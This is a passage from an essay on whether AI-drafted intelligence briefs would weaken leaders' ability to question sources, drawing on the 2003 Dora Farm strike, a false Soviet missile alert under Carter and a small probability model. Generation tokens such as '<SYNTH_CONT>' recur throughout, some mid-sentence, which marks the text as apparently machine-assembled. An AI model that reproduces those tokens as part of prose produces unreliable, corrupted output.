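Sometimes leaders got an immediate answer, but from someone other than the expert. In August 1991 the elder Bush read a CIA warning of a possible coup in the Soviet Union and asked Gates, "Should I take this seriously?" Gates said yes and explained why. He had spent much of his career studying the Soviet Union, but nothing in the exchange indicates that he had dealt with the sources.

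From early 2007 George W. Bush regularly met the analysts who had written the papers he was reading, in sessions known as "deep dives". Almost 100 sessions, involving more than 200 analysts, had taken place when Thomas Fingar, who supervised the daily brief, described them, and he thought fewer than five had gone badly. The sessions made it more likely that a question would reach someone who knew the subject, but officials scheduled many of them weeks or months ahead, which is impossible in a sudden crisis.

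### When there is no time to ask

On 19 March 2003, the day Bush ordered the invasion of Iraq, CIA informants reported that Saddam Hussein would probably spend the night at Dora Farm, a compound near Baghdad. In *Plan of Attack*, the journalist Bob Woodward writes that CIA officers took the report to the Pentagon at 3.15 in the afternoon, and that Bush gave the order to bomb the compound at 7.12, three minutes before the military's deadline.

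Bush asked who the sources were and how good they were. The head of the CIA's Iraq operations group, whom Woodward calls Saul, was in the room and said that the main contact was one of the agency's more reliable Iraqi sources and that the information was "about 75 percent certain". The question would normally have passed through a briefer, an analyst and a reports officer, but Saul, a collector, answered it in moments. If software had merged the informants' reports and Tenet had arrived with only the resulting page, Bush might have had no answer to the same question by 7.15.

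However, Saul's presence didn't bring out everything that mattered. One informant had mentioned a *manzul*, which is Arabic for either a place of refuge or a bunker. The CIA's team leader, who was on a mountain in northern Iraq, knew the word was ambiguous and chose "bunker". In Woodward's account of the White House meeting, nobody raises the other translation. Cruise missiles couldn't penetrate a bunker, so the air force sent two stealth aircraft through air defences that nobody had yet attacked. The strike missed Saddam, and that May CBS News reported that American soldiers had searched the site and found no bunker. A system that kept the original Arabic beside the translation could have shown the president's advisers both meanings.

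Secrecy also limited the number of people in the discussion. Tenet refused to describe the report by telephone, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, joined only at about 5.15. Powell found it a little curious that the informants had learned so much, but he recommended the strike. More recently, the Trump administration has tightly restricted access to the daily brief, according to a CNN report cited in Engelsberg Ideas' *The US President's daily dose of intelligence*. That would leave fewer colleagues who have read the same brief as the president and could question it.

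A nuclear alert leaves a leader far less time than four hours. In *From the Shadows* (1996), Gates writes that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security advisor, at three in the morning to say that Soviet missiles were on their way. Carter would have had between three and seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. About a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Someone had put an exercise tape into the computer system. Carter's ability to ask questions made no difference, because others had already checked the warning.

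A short deadline can therefore support both arguments. Suppose an informed person is in the room, or on the line, in one crisis out of five. In that crisis the chance of catching a bad source is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. In the other four nobody can answer in time, so the chance is zero with or without AI. The average across all five is 6.4 per cent. The continuity argument is right about the four crises in which leaders have no check for AI to remove, and the removal argument is right about the fifth, in which one person is the only check. Written sourcing that may arrive up to 30 days later doesn't help in any of them.

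A deadline also makes good records more valuable. Software could find the scheduler's earlier mistakes in his file and show them to the president within seconds, faster than any chain of telephone calls. But the CIA would have to give the software access to the file before the crisis began.

### Questions that need no source detail

A serious objection to the removal argument is that leaders can challenge an assessment without knowing anything about its sources. Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, the CIA predicted that Daniel Ortega would beat Violeta Chamorro. The elder Bush bet his briefer an ice cream cone that the agency was wrong and, as Treverton recounts, won. He seems to have relied on his own feel for politics. The WMD Commission urged the younger Bush to have analysts pressed on how much they didn't know, "sometimes to the point of discomfort", and a leader can do that without learning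 the sources' names.

A president could ask about the tanks why cancelled leave points to an attack when leave is cancelled every spring, or what else would explain the wagons. AI might even make such questions easier to ask. Participants in the study by Hughes and colleagues suggested using it to argue against an assessment and offer other views. If leaders test assessments mostly by asking such questions, they would lose much less than the removal argument implies.

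But questions about reasoning and alternatives do little to expose a source who lies as plausibly as Curveball did. A good list of alternatives might include fabrication, but somebody would still have to find out whether the source was lying.

Questions about consequences are more useful, because the answers can help even if the source is bad. At Dora Farm, Bush asked whether Saddam might have put children there and how the world would react to pictures of dead civilians. A president worried about the tanks could ask what the country would lose by waiting a day. The army may be able to move troops into defensive positions and send them home if the trains turn out to carry tractors. The president could then act without settling whether the scheduler is right. But a first strike can't be reversed, and if waiting is as dangerous as striking, the president still needs to know how good the source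 is.

### Catches that the model leaves out

The three steps cover only the bad sources that leaders expose by asking. Agencies also weed out bad sources before an assessment reaches leaders, and AI might be better at this than people. Suppose human analysts let 40 bad sources in every 100 through to leaders. Leaders catch 12 per cent of those, about five, and rely on the other 35. With machine drafts and no informed analyst, leaders would catch only about one, but they would rely on no more bad sources than before if the software let through 36 instead of 40. A program that could detect when the CIA and its ally were paying the same man might easily achieve that.

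Defenders of the removal argument will probably find this objection the hardest to answer, since a small improvement early on would make up for a large proportional loss at the end. They can reply that no published test shows fusion systems letting fewer bad sources through, and that the systems add mistakes of their own, such as citing the wrong report. They can also point out that an agency could use the software for screening and keep the informed analyst too, so the benefit of screening is no reason to give up the analyst.

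The model also leaves out the preparation analysts do when they expect hard questions. Treverton reports that the CIA's analytic arm rehearsed its people before they faced George W. Bush. An analyst preparing this way might call the reports officer about the word "indirect", learn about the two earlier mistakes, and change "likely" to "roughly even chance" the night before. The president would never need to ask, so the 12 per cent would not include the correction. This favours the removal argument, because AI could take away more than leaders' own questions suggest.

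A defender of the continuity argument might reply that engineers can put the same hard questions to the software before it releases a draft. That could work well for anything in the files the software is allowed to read, but it would do less for a leader who wants to judge the author. Joshua Bolten, the younger Bush's chief of staff, said that the president often suspected bias in what he read and found it hard to get past that suspicion without talking to the writer. Treverton thinks that 20 minutes with an expert analyst lets an official "calibrate the expert". If software wrote the draft, the official could calibrate only the officer who approved it, who might have read it for the first time that morning.
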